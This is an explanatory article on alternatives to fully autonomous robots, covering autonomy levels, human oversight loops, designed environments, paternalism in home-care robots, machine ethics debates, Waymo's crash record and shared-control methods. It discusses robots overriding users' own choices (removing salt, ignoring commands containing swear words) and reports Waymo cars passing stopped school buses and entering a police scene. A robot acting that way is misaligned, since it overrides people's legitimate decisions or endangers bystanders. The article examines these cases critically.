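# Alternatives to fully autonomous robots: sharing decisions with people and designing environments that guide action

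## What does it mean to leave a decision to a robot, a person or the environment?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through moving parts such as wheels or a gripper. Very few robots have a human shape, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes, and typical industrial robots blindly follow instructions. Others choose some of their actions as they work, a capacity engineers call autonomy. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the international standard for robot vocabulary, which requires a robot to have only "a degree of autonomy". Roboticists have generally treated more autonomy as the goal, but a designer can instead give some of the decisions to a person, or arrange the robot's surroundings so that few difficult decisions come up.

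*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) borrows the example of washing dishes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A humanoid robot that stands at the sink and judges every object for itself may scrub a non-stick skillet with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. The instruction "wash dishes" is also vague, because it does not specify whether the robot should look for dirty cups around the house, put the clean ones away or sweep up broken glass.

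The same robot could instead stop when it reaches the skillet and ask its owner what to do. The owner tells it to use the soft sponge. This saves the skillet if the owner is available and the robot recognizes that it is unsure. The robot could still damage the tablet, because it has no reason to ask about an object it has confidently classified as a plate.

A dishwasher does the job with far less intelligence than either. It sprays water over dishes racked inside a closed box and never has to identify what it is washing. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, widens the term to mean the bounded setting in which a machine of limited ability can do its task acceptably, and making such a setting is envelopment. He describes the dishwasher as a robot that people buy together with its envelope. He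 credits envelopment with much of the progress of drones and driverless vehicles. Robbins goes further and holds that AI-powered machines should not be used without it.

### Degrees and functions of autonomy

*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses, and act to reach some goal of its task, all without external control. Many researchers still use this definition. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, on a scale from teleoperation, in which a distant person directly controls the robot's movement, to full autonomy.

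A single machine's sensing, planning and acting can also fall at different points on that scale. A robot arm at the sink might detect the skillet with its own camera, leave the choice of brush to the owner, and then scrub unaided. Simply calling the arm autonomous or not autonomous would describe it poorly, because it senses and acts by itself but a person does part of its planning.

Several fields have turned the scale into numbered levels. Carmakers and regulators use the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). An older scheme by Sheridan and Verplank, which *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (2022) summarises, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the machine does what the operator requires. Further up, it offers the operator a range of options, and at the highest level it makes all the decisions.

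One robot can switch between levels of autonomy. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes kitchen robots that a user commands through an eye tracker and an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot with eye movements, looks at an object to select it, and issues each action through the EEG. At the middle level, the robot drives itself to a kitchen landmark the user looks at, but the user still selects objects and gives high-level commands. At the level called full automation, the user picks a food or drink, and the robot does all the moving and handling.

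Even then, a person has chosen the drink, but researchers do not usually count that against a robot's autonomy. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review from 2025, records who decides each action, separately for movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display, and it classes a robot as fully autonomous even when a human set the task. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. Hardly anyone wants a dishwasher to choose its own goals, and arguments over household robots, delivery robots and driverless cars are mostly about self-sufficiency, or who makes the decisions within a task that a person has already set.

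### In, on and out of the loop

A machine that controls something works in a loop: it observes, chooses an action, acts, and observes the result. Engineers describe a person's role in the machine's decisions by where the person is relative to this loop.

With a human in the loop, a person supplies, approves or corrects some of the robot's decisions before they take effect. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use a stricter version in which the system takes no action without human approval. They recommend it for separate decisions with long gaps between them. In their example of trajectory planning, the software proposes a path, the operator has time to examine it, and the craft moves only after the operator agrees.

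A human on the loop watches a robot act by itself and can intervene. Hobbs and Li think this arrangement is suitable where a person could not decide fast enough, or where approving every step would be pointless. A driver whose car steers itself is a human on the loop. Robbins reported in 2019 that Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in case they needed to take over.

A person who is out of the loop gives at most some initial guidance, and the machine does the rest. Hobbs and Li reserve this arrangement for situations where the machine can't communicate regularly with an operator. A spacecraft landing on a distant planet is one example, because a radio command from Earth would arrive too late to correct its descent.

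A machine can also monitor a person. American F-16 fighter jets carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, which monitors the aircraft while the pilot flies. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It waits until a human pilot would already have reacted, so it rarely interferes with the mission. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since the Air Force introduced it in 2014. The system contains no machine learning, and it overrules a trained human for those few seconds, so a machine can have a great deal of authority over one decision without being autonomous in much else.

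### Before the robot runs, and while it runs

All of these loop positions describe what people do while the robot is working, but much of the deciding happens earlier. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviews 500 papers that mention autonomy in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those measured autonomy by how little a human operator does while the robot is running. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and distinguish it from five other forms.

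One of the five concerns decisions made before the robot starts. For example, two robots have to cross a building. A programmer has written out every move for the first: forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre. The second has been given a destination and works out a route as it goes. Nobody intervenes on the way, so the two have equal operational autonomy, but a person made practically all of the first robot's decisions in advance. Kim and colleagues describe the second robot as high in "non-deterministic autonomy", the degree to which nobody has specified its behaviour beforehand. They concede that they do not know how to measure this. One could count the "if" statements in the code, or the variety of places where the robot might have to work, but the program would still determine what the robot does in any given situation.

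Arranging a robot's surroundings is another way of deciding in advance. Whoever puts up a cage settles beforehand where the robot cannot go, just as the programmer of the scripted robot settles where it will go. For working out who made a decision, cages and programs therefore belong together. The taxonomy is less helpful here because it treats a cage as a limit on the robot's "physical autonomy", which it classes as something the robot expresses during the run.

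Kim and colleagues treat the person's and the robot's contributions during a run as independent, so involving a person need not reduce what the robot contributes. They reject the common assumption that if a person does ninety per cent of the work, the robot does ten. A teleoperated robot contributes almost nothing of its own and would stand idle without its operator. In a drone swarm, the operator and the drones are both heavily involved. A robot that wanders at random has no operator and no goal, so neither a person nor the robot is directing it.

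A person and a robot collaborate when both contribute to a decision. In simultaneous control, they act at the same time, for example when a robot arm picks items off a shelf while a person sets its direction and speed. Shared control, in its usual narrow sense, is a form of simultaneous control that continuously combines human and robot commands during one movement or task. In exchanged control, they take turns, for example when a person carries a robot vacuum from room to room and leaves it to clean each one. Each transfer of control is called a handover.

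### The user on the spot and the remote worker

The person working with a robot may be beside it or in a distant office. The user of the kitchen robots is in the room, wants the drink, and will notice at once if the wrong one arrives. A remote worker usually has only the information from the robot's cameras and other sensors, and the result affects someone else. But a remote worker can be a trained specialist, and can help another robot when the first doesn't need help.

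How much of that worker's time a robot takes depends on the job. In remote driving, or teleoperation, the worker controls the robot's movement directly. In remote assistance, the worker advises a robot that stays in charge of its own movement, for example when a robotaxi gets stuck in a confusing scene. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, notes that a fully teleoperated robot occupies a person for the entire task, whereas a delivery robot can receive orders and supervision at intervals and work alone in between.

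People who merely share a space with a robot may also react differently depending on who controls it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which participants were less likely to swerve out of the way of an autonomous robot than of a teleoperated one.

### How surroundings take over a decision

Environmental regulation means arranging a robot's physical or digital surroundings to prevent, prompt or simplify its actions. Robbins's examples cover all three, though he does not sort them this way.

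The environment can block a robot's actions. Robbins imagines a machine with rotating blades and swinging hammers. Nobody knows anything else about it, including what data trained it, what it senses, or how it selects a target. He would still accept it inside a protected arena like the one in the television series *Robot Wars*, because the arena keeps the hammers away from the audience, even though it doesn't improve the machine's choices. A robot vacuum is similarly confined to a single floor of a home, which its owner can check for problems beforehand. Barriers can also be digital. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can output only legal moves. Robbins remarks that even if someone fed it live security footage from all over the world, it would still produce only harmless Go moves.

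Environments can also signal which action is right. A driverless car that finds stop signs with a camera may miss one in heavy fog or under a splash of mud. Robbins suggests building sensors into the road that the car can read easily. A signal gives weaker protection than a wall, however, because if the sensors fail or the car's software misreads them, nothing physically stops the car.

They can also remove the need to choose. The dishwasher's box does this because the machine doesn't have to tell the objects inside it apart. Robbins describes an equivalent for driverless cars, in which roads are closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and every sign and painted line emits a signal. A car on such a road would never have to predict whether a cyclist is about to turn. But other people would lose the use of the road, and Robbins thinks that some envelopes would not be worth having.

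An automated system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, times) its makers designed it for. An envelope alters or encloses the space around a machine, whereas an operational design domain specifies where and when people may use the machine in the world as it is. If a carmaker restricts a self-driving function to dry motorways in daylight, the domain is narrow although the motorway has not changed. In 2019 Robbins complained that the public could not find out such conditions for cars already on the road. For example, he could not tell whether their autonomous mode was meant only for recently built roads on clear, sunny days.

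### Mixed arrangements and "full" autonomy

Deployed robots rarely fit one arrangement. A vacuum that spends twenty minutes cleaning a room unaided has full operational autonomy for that time, but over a whole afternoon it depends on its owner to carry it between rooms. Throughout, it also depends on walls and on a floor that somebody has cleared. The kitchen robots combine the user's choice of drink, the robot's own driving and, in the middle setting, a set of landmarks that reduces the possible destinations to a short list.

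This makes the phrase "full autonomy" awkward. Kim and colleagues find its meaning clear for operational autonomy, where an operator is hardly involved, but unclear for their five other forms. The same problem arises in medicine. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. Otherwise, a single label could cover both a robot that makes an incision after a surgeon has approved it and one that needs no approval, a difference that would presumably matter to patients.

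In the strict sense, a fully autonomous robot chooses and carries out its actions within a task without human input while it runs and without surroundings specially arranged for it. The humanoid at the sink would qualify. The dishwasher would not, because although nobody helps it during the cycle, it works entirely inside a box built for washing dishes. Even with the box, the person loading the rack still has to decide whether to put the non-stick pan in.

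## Why not let the robot decide everything?

Better robots would resolve some objections to full autonomy, such as the worry that the humanoid at the sink might ruin a skillet by picking the wrong brush. But the owner may want to decide for herself how to treat her own pans, however good the robot is.

### Objections that weaken as robots improve

The most familiar objection concerns unforeseen situations:

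1. A robot working among people will meet situations that its makers did not foresee.
2. In some of these situations, it will do something harmful.
3. A person who could step in, or a more restricted setting, would prevent much of this harm at a reasonable cost.
4. The robot should therefore not decide alone in that setting.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step for a home or a public street. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service, provides examples of the second. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* describes Waymo cars in Texas that ignored the stop signs on school buses while children were getting off, one that stopped on a light rail track, and another that drove into the middle of an active police situation. Waymo recalled and changed its software to deal with the school buses. Such repairs gradually weaken the second step, but they come only after the cars have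 made the mistake in public. The third step is about people, and it can fail however bad the robot is, because the person may be slow or inattentive.

A similar argument applies to vague instructions such as "wash the dishes." The robot will sometimes guess wrong about what the user meant, and asking takes a few seconds, so it should ask. A robot that had worked in the same kitchen for a year would presumably guess right more often and have less reason to ask.

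The argument from poor judgement depends even more on the state of the technology. If the reason for leaving a decision to a person is that they would decide better, the same reasoning supports leaving it to the robot once its judgement is better than theirs.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues more broadly that risks to people grow as users cede more control to a system. It concerns software agents, many of them built around language models, that work out their own steps towards a goal. The paper defines "fully autonomous" as able to write and run code beyond limits set in advance. The humanoid at the sink could work entirely alone and still not meet that definition. The paper argues that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, are preferable, but that their merits depend on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the kind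 of human involvement.

Giving a robot more control does not always add risk. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets out of imminent crashes, takes control from the pilot and makes flying safer. Ceding control adds risk when the machine makes worse decisions than the person would have, so the argument from risk also weakens as machines improve. But a more capable machine may do more damage when it goes wrong.

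### Objections that would remain

Even if a robot never misperceived anything and always predicted the results of its actions correctly, people could still object that some decisions are not the robot's to make. A competent adult is entitled to decide matters that mainly concern her own life. A robot that decides them for her takes that choice away from her even when it chooses well, so it should leave those decisions to her.

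Another objection is that people who share a building follow different norms. A robot that acts among them has to follow some norm, and whoever chooses that norm imposes it on those who disagree. With more data, the robot could learn which norms are common, but a common norm can still be wrong.

Finally, someone has to explain a serious decision and accept blame if it was wrong. If a robot cannot do this, a person must, and it is hard to hold someone accountable for a choice they neither made nor could have changed. Better performance would make blame necessary less often, but it would not make the robot a suitable target for it.

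### The home-care robot and the salt

ROB-IN is a publicly funded Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home and can largely look after themselves. The robot would fetch things, help with eating and drinking, call relatives, run physical and cognitive exercises, and collect health information for carers. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) uses this project to ask when a robot may interfere with someone for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

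Liedo imagines a user who ought to avoid salt and a robot that has the correct medical information. The user adds salt anyway, because she has forgotten, because she feels well and does not take the advice seriously, or because she has decided not to look after herself in this way. A relative might try to take the salt away, and people could argue about whether that was acceptable. Liedo thinks the robot must not take it away.

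ROB-IN is for competent adults, who have the right to make unwise choices. Liedo says a user who lost the capacity to decide would no longer be suitable for this type of robot. She also draws on Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that paternalism is acceptable only within the right kind of relationship. A family member may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger who did so would be overstepping, even though the sweets are just as bad for the child. On this view, a robot cannot have the kind of relationship that would entitle it to interfere, however much medical information it has. And since the user still has family and doctors, nobody needs to leave such conflicts to the robot.

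ROB-IN could still remind the user to take her medicine. Liedo also allows the robot to take part in an intervention that people have decided on and supervise, and this exception could be large. If the robot reports the user's salt use to her daughter, who then empties the salt cellar, the robot has not overridden anyone, but the user has still lost the decision. As safeguards, Liedo says the user should have a high level of control over what information reaches relatives and health staff, and should always be able to tell the robot to stop or go away. Her analysis is prospective, and she leaves it to later studies to find out how people live with the robot.

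### Seven troubles with following norms

Many researchers hope to make robots behave acceptably by teaching them social norms, the mostly unwritten rules that people follow because others expect them to. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue that people follow plenty of bad norms, and describe seven ways a robot that follows norms can go wrong.

Three of these problems arise when someone chooses the norms. The first is bias. A company might ask western European service workers how a receptionist should behave and build a robot that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. A Muslim woman who wears a veil could reasonably object. The second is paternalism. For example, a designer who dislikes swearing might build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Letting users vote would avoid this but lead to the third problem, a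 tyranny of the majority. If 51 per cent want a norm and 49 per cent do not, almost half the people who helped to program the robot will think it behaves wrongly. Requiring a larger majority would not necessarily help, because large majorities have supported racial segregation and the exclusion of women from voting.

People's behaviour can be misleading evidence of what they want in two more ways. In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group follow a norm that many of them privately dislike, because each believes that the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite research by Prentice and Miller on students who drank heavily for this reason. A robot that learned from these students' behaviour would adopt a norm that many of them disliked, and would make that norm seem popular. Improving the robot's learning would only make it reproduce the norm more accurately. People also keep to familiar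 habits they openly reject, which Coggins and Steinert call a path of least resistance. Staff who believe in equal treatment may still recommend a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female voice for one that helps.

The last two problems concern changing norms. Norms go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did when COVID-19 arrived. A robot that updates too slowly keeps the old norm in place, while one that updates too quickly may treat one person's rudeness as a new custom. Robots can also change how people behave. Some regular users of voice assistants, for example, have started to give other people curt commands. If a robot had a nurse's bedside manner but not a nurse's abilities, patients would have to remember what they could safely ask it to do, and nurses would have to remember not to leave it alone with patients for too long.

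Coggins and Steinert do not want researchers to give up on such robots. They recommend that developers read the sociology and political theory of norms, and that robots keep updating their catalogue of norms, for example through continuous retraining on current material. They also recommend that users and other stakeholders, including people from marginalised groups, help design the robots. Focus groups could ask people whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect it.

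These remedies involve users mainly while developers are still working out what the robot should do. Retraining may continue to draw on users' behaviour afterwards, but it does not let them decide anything. None of the remedies involves arranging the robot's surroundings. Focus groups would probably help with pluralistic ignorance, though people who hide their opinions from colleagues may hide them from a focus group too. For the receptionist, it might be simpler to have the robot say nothing about clothing and leave the matter to a human colleague.

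### Could the robot reason about right and wrong?

Another response is to build robots that can reason about moral questions themselves, which machine ethicists call artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher who also argues for envelopment, define such an agent as a robot that reasons morally without real-time human input and goes beyond decisions about safety. They examine the reasons machine ethicists have given for building such robots and reject all of them.

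A robot can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. A life may be at stake, but the human operator decides what to do. Similarly, trainers make sure that a therapy dog in a care home is safe and reliable, and nobody requires the dog to reason about ethics. Robots therefore don't necessarily need moral reasoning just because they will work in hospitals.

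Van Wynsberghe and Robbins apply the same thinking to harm. People prevent injuries by putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, and by keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather call a robot designed not to hurt people "safe" than "moral", because "moral" may lead users to believe that the machine cares about them. Some machine ethicists argue that complex robots need moral competence because their behaviour is unpredictable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where such robots operate, and they point to AlphaGo, whose unpredictable moves cannot hurt anyone. They also find it inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and still expect people to trust it.

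Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's remaining replies concern ethics itself. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Ethical theories differ on what the car should do. Anyone who claims that robots would reason better than people needs a standard of moral truth to judge them by, and every such standard faces serious objections. Even if robots did reason better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that machine ethicists must find better reasons, and they call for a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

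Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer them point by point. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they think a robot may need moral reasoning in three kinds of case: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else of value. For example, a robot built only for safety might insist that a patient take his medicine even though he has a right to refuse it. Even in these cases, they add the condition that leaving the judgement to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

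Their main example is a car that cannot stop in time and must either continue and kill several people or swerve and kill one. There is no time to consult a human. Restricting the car to roads without pedestrians would reduce such cases, but another car could still break down in front of it, and people everywhere else would still be exposed to human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. They also ask why a breathalyser lock that cannot consider the woman's situation would be better than a car that tries to.

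The car example shows that some choices must be made too quickly for a person to take part, but not that the car must do the moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan describe a simple version of the car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller number. They class it as a basic moral agent because its program explicitly represents an ethical principle. But a person chose that principle in advance, and the car only does the counting. Alejandro Rosas, writing in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, thinks designers should program cars to comply with the law in such dilemmas, so that the cars need to reason only about the facts. The case for moral reasoning by the car is therefore strongest where a choice must be made too quickly for a human and situations vary too much for anyone to settle the choice beforehand.

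That paper contains separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from eight researchers, who disagree with one another. Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, agrees that machines with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable. But he thinks the plea to halt their commercial development came too early, since only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed in 2019. Susan and Michael Anderson want to keep humans involved in decisions where people disagree about the ethics. They also deny that ethics is only about preventing harm, because a robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to keep him out of the path of a car. Fabio Fossa argues that if driving requires moral judgement from a human, then a driverless car must either have some substitute for that judgement or drive without it. Poulsen would put safety first and allow moral reasoning only within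 preset limits. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, but locks her out of the controls if she is about to hit someone.

The moratorium is itself paternalistic, because it would protect buyers by taking a choice away from them, even if they knew exactly what they were buying. If the worry is that the word "moral" misleads people, a rule about advertising would address it. The breathalyser case does not clearly support a ban either, because ordinary ignition locks create the same problem without any moral reasoning. People might also keep their moral skills if the machines showed their reasoning, since someone would still have to examine and challenge it.

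*Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, surveys ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. One openly favours building artificial moral agents, two argue against it, and seven take neither side. A single reviewer found the papers by following references from an initial set, so the counts can't be taken as representative of the field. Still, they suggest that the papers by van Wynsberghe and Robbins and by Formosa and Ryan are unusual in how firmly they take sides.

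### The case for autonomy

People cannot help with a decision that is over before they notice it. Ben Byford, who also co-wrote the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, cites research suggesting that it may be too optimistic to expect people in a self-driving car to stay alert. He concludes that it may be safer never to hand control to them at short notice. Fossa adds that designers could make robots freeze whenever a moral question came up, but few people would want such robots.

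Communication can also fail, on Earth as well as in space. A delivery robot that needs remote approval for every movement will stop wherever the signal drops, possibly in the middle of a crossing.

People also make mistakes that robots do not. They drive when they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Formosa and Ryan point out that a driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct. A car might have time to apply moral considerations explicitly, which they think would be better.

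The argument from independence applies especially to home robots. Poulsen and the Andersons point to a shortage of human carers. The Andersons give the example of someone who wants to stay in her own home but has no trained person available to help her. If her robot needs a remote worker's approval before each task, she has to wait for a stranger, who may also see inside her home through the robot's cameras. Liedo notes that older people may feel uncomfortable and change their behaviour when a camera or robot monitors them.

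This is compatible with Liedo's objection to paternalism. For decisions that belong to the user, whether the robot does what she has chosen matters more than whether it acts without help. A robot that fetches the salt unaided when its user asks has a great deal of operational autonomy and takes no decision away from her. If a nurse controlled the robot from a distance, the nurse could refuse to let her have the salt.

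### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis are a test, on public roads, of whether a robot can make fast decisions well. In February 2026, BGR reported the company's claim that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver and had 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human-driven vehicles.

Waymo has since raised that figure to 95 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents* says the figure covers crashes causing serious injury or death, and gives reductions of 93 per cent for collisions with pedestrians and 86 per cent for those with cyclists. For injuries of any severity, Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes. If 841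 fewer crashes is an 82 per cent reduction, Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance, and its own cars had about 185. Reports differ on the distance. The Electrek article that Slashdot links to gives 271 million miles, and Fakti.bg gives more than 350 million kilometres, or about 217 million miles.

All these numbers come from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using federal crash data from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study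 finds*.

The 81 per cent is very close to Waymo's own figure for injuries in general, but it does not confirm the claim about serious injuries. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, 50 million miles comes to about 64 crashes, too few to learn much about the rare ones that kill or badly injure someone.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never report to the police, so the researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They kept an estimated 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, and a different judgement would have changed the result. The human figure includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of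 human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to do less damage. But some of the crashes counted against Waymo may have been other drivers' fault.

The results also varied between cities. ConsumerAffairs puts Waymo's crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4 per cent higher, although the sample was small and, as Jacobs notes, Waymo was still testing there. Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, even though some of their sensors do not need visible light. Other companies' crash rates are hard to compare because the companies do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive.

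Even with these reservations, Waymo's cars have probably been considerably safer than the average driver in most of the places where they operate. But this record is much weaker evidence for full autonomy, because the cars drive without a human only in specific, mapped areas and can get advice from remote workers when their software has trouble interpreting a scene. The IIHS compared this whole arrangement with human drivers. Finding out whether full autonomy would be safer still would require comparing the same cars with and without the remote advice, and inside and outside the mapped areas.

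Crash rates also can't determine who should decide where the cars may go. BGR reports that residents of some neighbourhoods put up "No Waymo" signs after the incidents with school buses and other mishaps. They may be overestimating the danger, but how much say they should have over their own streets is a separate question.

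## How can a robot and its user share control?

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and leaves the driving to the car. This is a simple case of supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal and the robot carries it out. Other arrangements let the person help make smaller decisions, such as whether an obstacle is safe to drive through or which way a robot arm should move in the next fraction of a second.

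### Setting the goal

Cheng and Zelinsky (2001), in *Supervised Autonomy*, describe a small mobile robot under supervisory control. The operator gives instructions such as "go forward" or "go through" a door, or picks out a target in the robot's camera image. An operator who steers a robot directly, by contrast, has to send commands constantly while keeping the robot safe.

The robot then drives itself. It compares each video frame with stored pictures of clear floor to find free space, and heads for the target. If a person walks into its path, it goes around them or stops, then carries on. In a tight corner, it turns on the spot until it can move again. It makes all these movements without waiting for the operator's approval. Afterwards, it can list what it did in the same plain terms as the instructions, such as going forward, following a wall and going through a door.

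A supervisor can also approve or veto individual actions. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, lists all ten of Sheridan's levels. At the fifth level, the computer acts only if a person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and goes ahead if they don't. A supervisor's absence therefore stops the computer from acting at the fifth level but not at the sixth.

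### Asking the person

Setting a goal doesn't help a robot that meets something it can't interpret. *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2002) describes a robot that stops or makes a long detour at a patch of tall grass because it can't tell from its sensors whether the grass is dangerous. Under the paper's alternative, collaborative control, the robot sends the operator a camera picture and asks whether there is an obstacle ahead. The operator interprets the picture, and the robot carries on driving.

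Their robots have a fixed list of questions, which a person answers with yes, no or a number. Several parts of the software may send questions at once, so a query manager stores them, puts urgent ones first and discards any that have expired. It also matches questions to people, using scores of up to 100. A novice scores 30 for both accuracy and expertise, a scientist 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and an expert 100 for both. "Can I drive through?" requires an expertise of 50, so a novice would not receive it. If the robot has stopped because of a collision danger, only the expert is accurate enough to decide whether to switch off its safeguards. But anyone can answer when its motors have stalled and it needs somebody to come and help.

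Fong and colleagues tried this in three demonstrations. In an office, a robot's sonar detected a cardboard cat as an obstacle, so the robot stopped and sent the operator a picture. The operator said it was safe to continue, and the robot drove on. In the second, a robot searched for "rocks" by their colour and consulted the operator whenever it found one. In the third, one operator worked with two robots and always saw the most urgent question first. Fong and colleagues report that even a novice's answers could help a robot a great deal. But they did not run a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other tasks. They also warn that faults become harder to reproduce, because the robot's behaviour depends on who is answering and when.

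The robot must still keep itself safe when nobody answers its questions, and it needs some rule for deciding when a question is worth interrupting the person. *Autonomy* suggests that collaboration between a robot and a person as peers may be harder than full autonomy, since the robot must be able to work alone at the right times and may also need social skills.

### Treating a suggestion as evidence

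Sometimes a person offers advice without being asked. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) begins with the example of a pilot who is flying low and knows there is another aircraft to the left, but an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The pilot might reason that a left turn would make sense if there were high ground ahead, and reconsider the situation.

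Asmar and Kochenderfer's software handles suggestions in a similar way. The robot keeps a probability for each possible state of the world. When a suggestion arrives, the robot estimates how likely a helper would be to make it in each state, multiplies each probability by that likelihood, and rescales the results so they add up to one. It then uses the new probabilities to choose its own action. To estimate the likelihoods, it assumes that the helper has the same objective and would usually recommend what the robot would do in a given state.

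One of their test problems is Tag, a game in which a simulated robot chases an opponent it cannot see. The robot has five possible actions: it can move in four directions or try to tag. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent probability to the opponent being north and 30 per cent to west. It also assumes that the helper makes the right suggestion 75 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four actions at random, which gives each of them a probability of 0.0625. The helper suggests west. The probability that the opponent is west becomes

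0.30 × 0.75 / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.84.

The robot goes west. Unlike a robot that had merely obeyed, it also keeps the new estimate for its later moves.

In Tag, the robot scored an average of −10.7 without help. With an all-knowing helper, it scored −1.6 if it obeyed every suggestion and −1.8 if it treated suggestions as evidence and trusted them highly. The advantage of treating suggestions as evidence was clearer in a version of RockSample, a game in which a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling. The obedient rover scored 16.9 but needed 8.4 suggestions that differed from its own choice, while the rover that treated suggestions as evidence scored 16.4 with 2.8. The latter could also do better than an unassisted rover when more than half of the suggestions were random. The helper in all these tests was a computer program, so they didn't measure how well the method handles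 the mistakes that people actually make.

If the owner of the non-stick skillet suggests the soft sponge simply because she likes it better, a robot that assumes they share an objective will still infer that the skillet scratches easily. It would pick up the right sponge but draw a false conclusion about the skillet, which could affect what it does with the next pan.

### Blending two commands

Questions and suggestions are too slow for steering a robot arm towards a cup. The arm's hand can move along three axes and rotate around each, but the joystick on a typical assistive arm controls only two of these six motions at a time. The user has to keep pressing a button to switch to the others. Shared control reduces this work by combining the user's command with one from the robot many times a second.

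The most common method is blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, set out in general form:

u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_robot

Here u_human is the user's command, u_robot is the command the robot computes, and u is the movement the arm makes. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. The user has direct control when a is 0, and the robot is fully autonomous when a is 1. If the user commands the hand to move forward at 10 centimetres a second, the robot's command is 10 centimetres a second to the left, and a is 0.25, the hand moves forward at 7.5 centimetres a second and left at 2.5.

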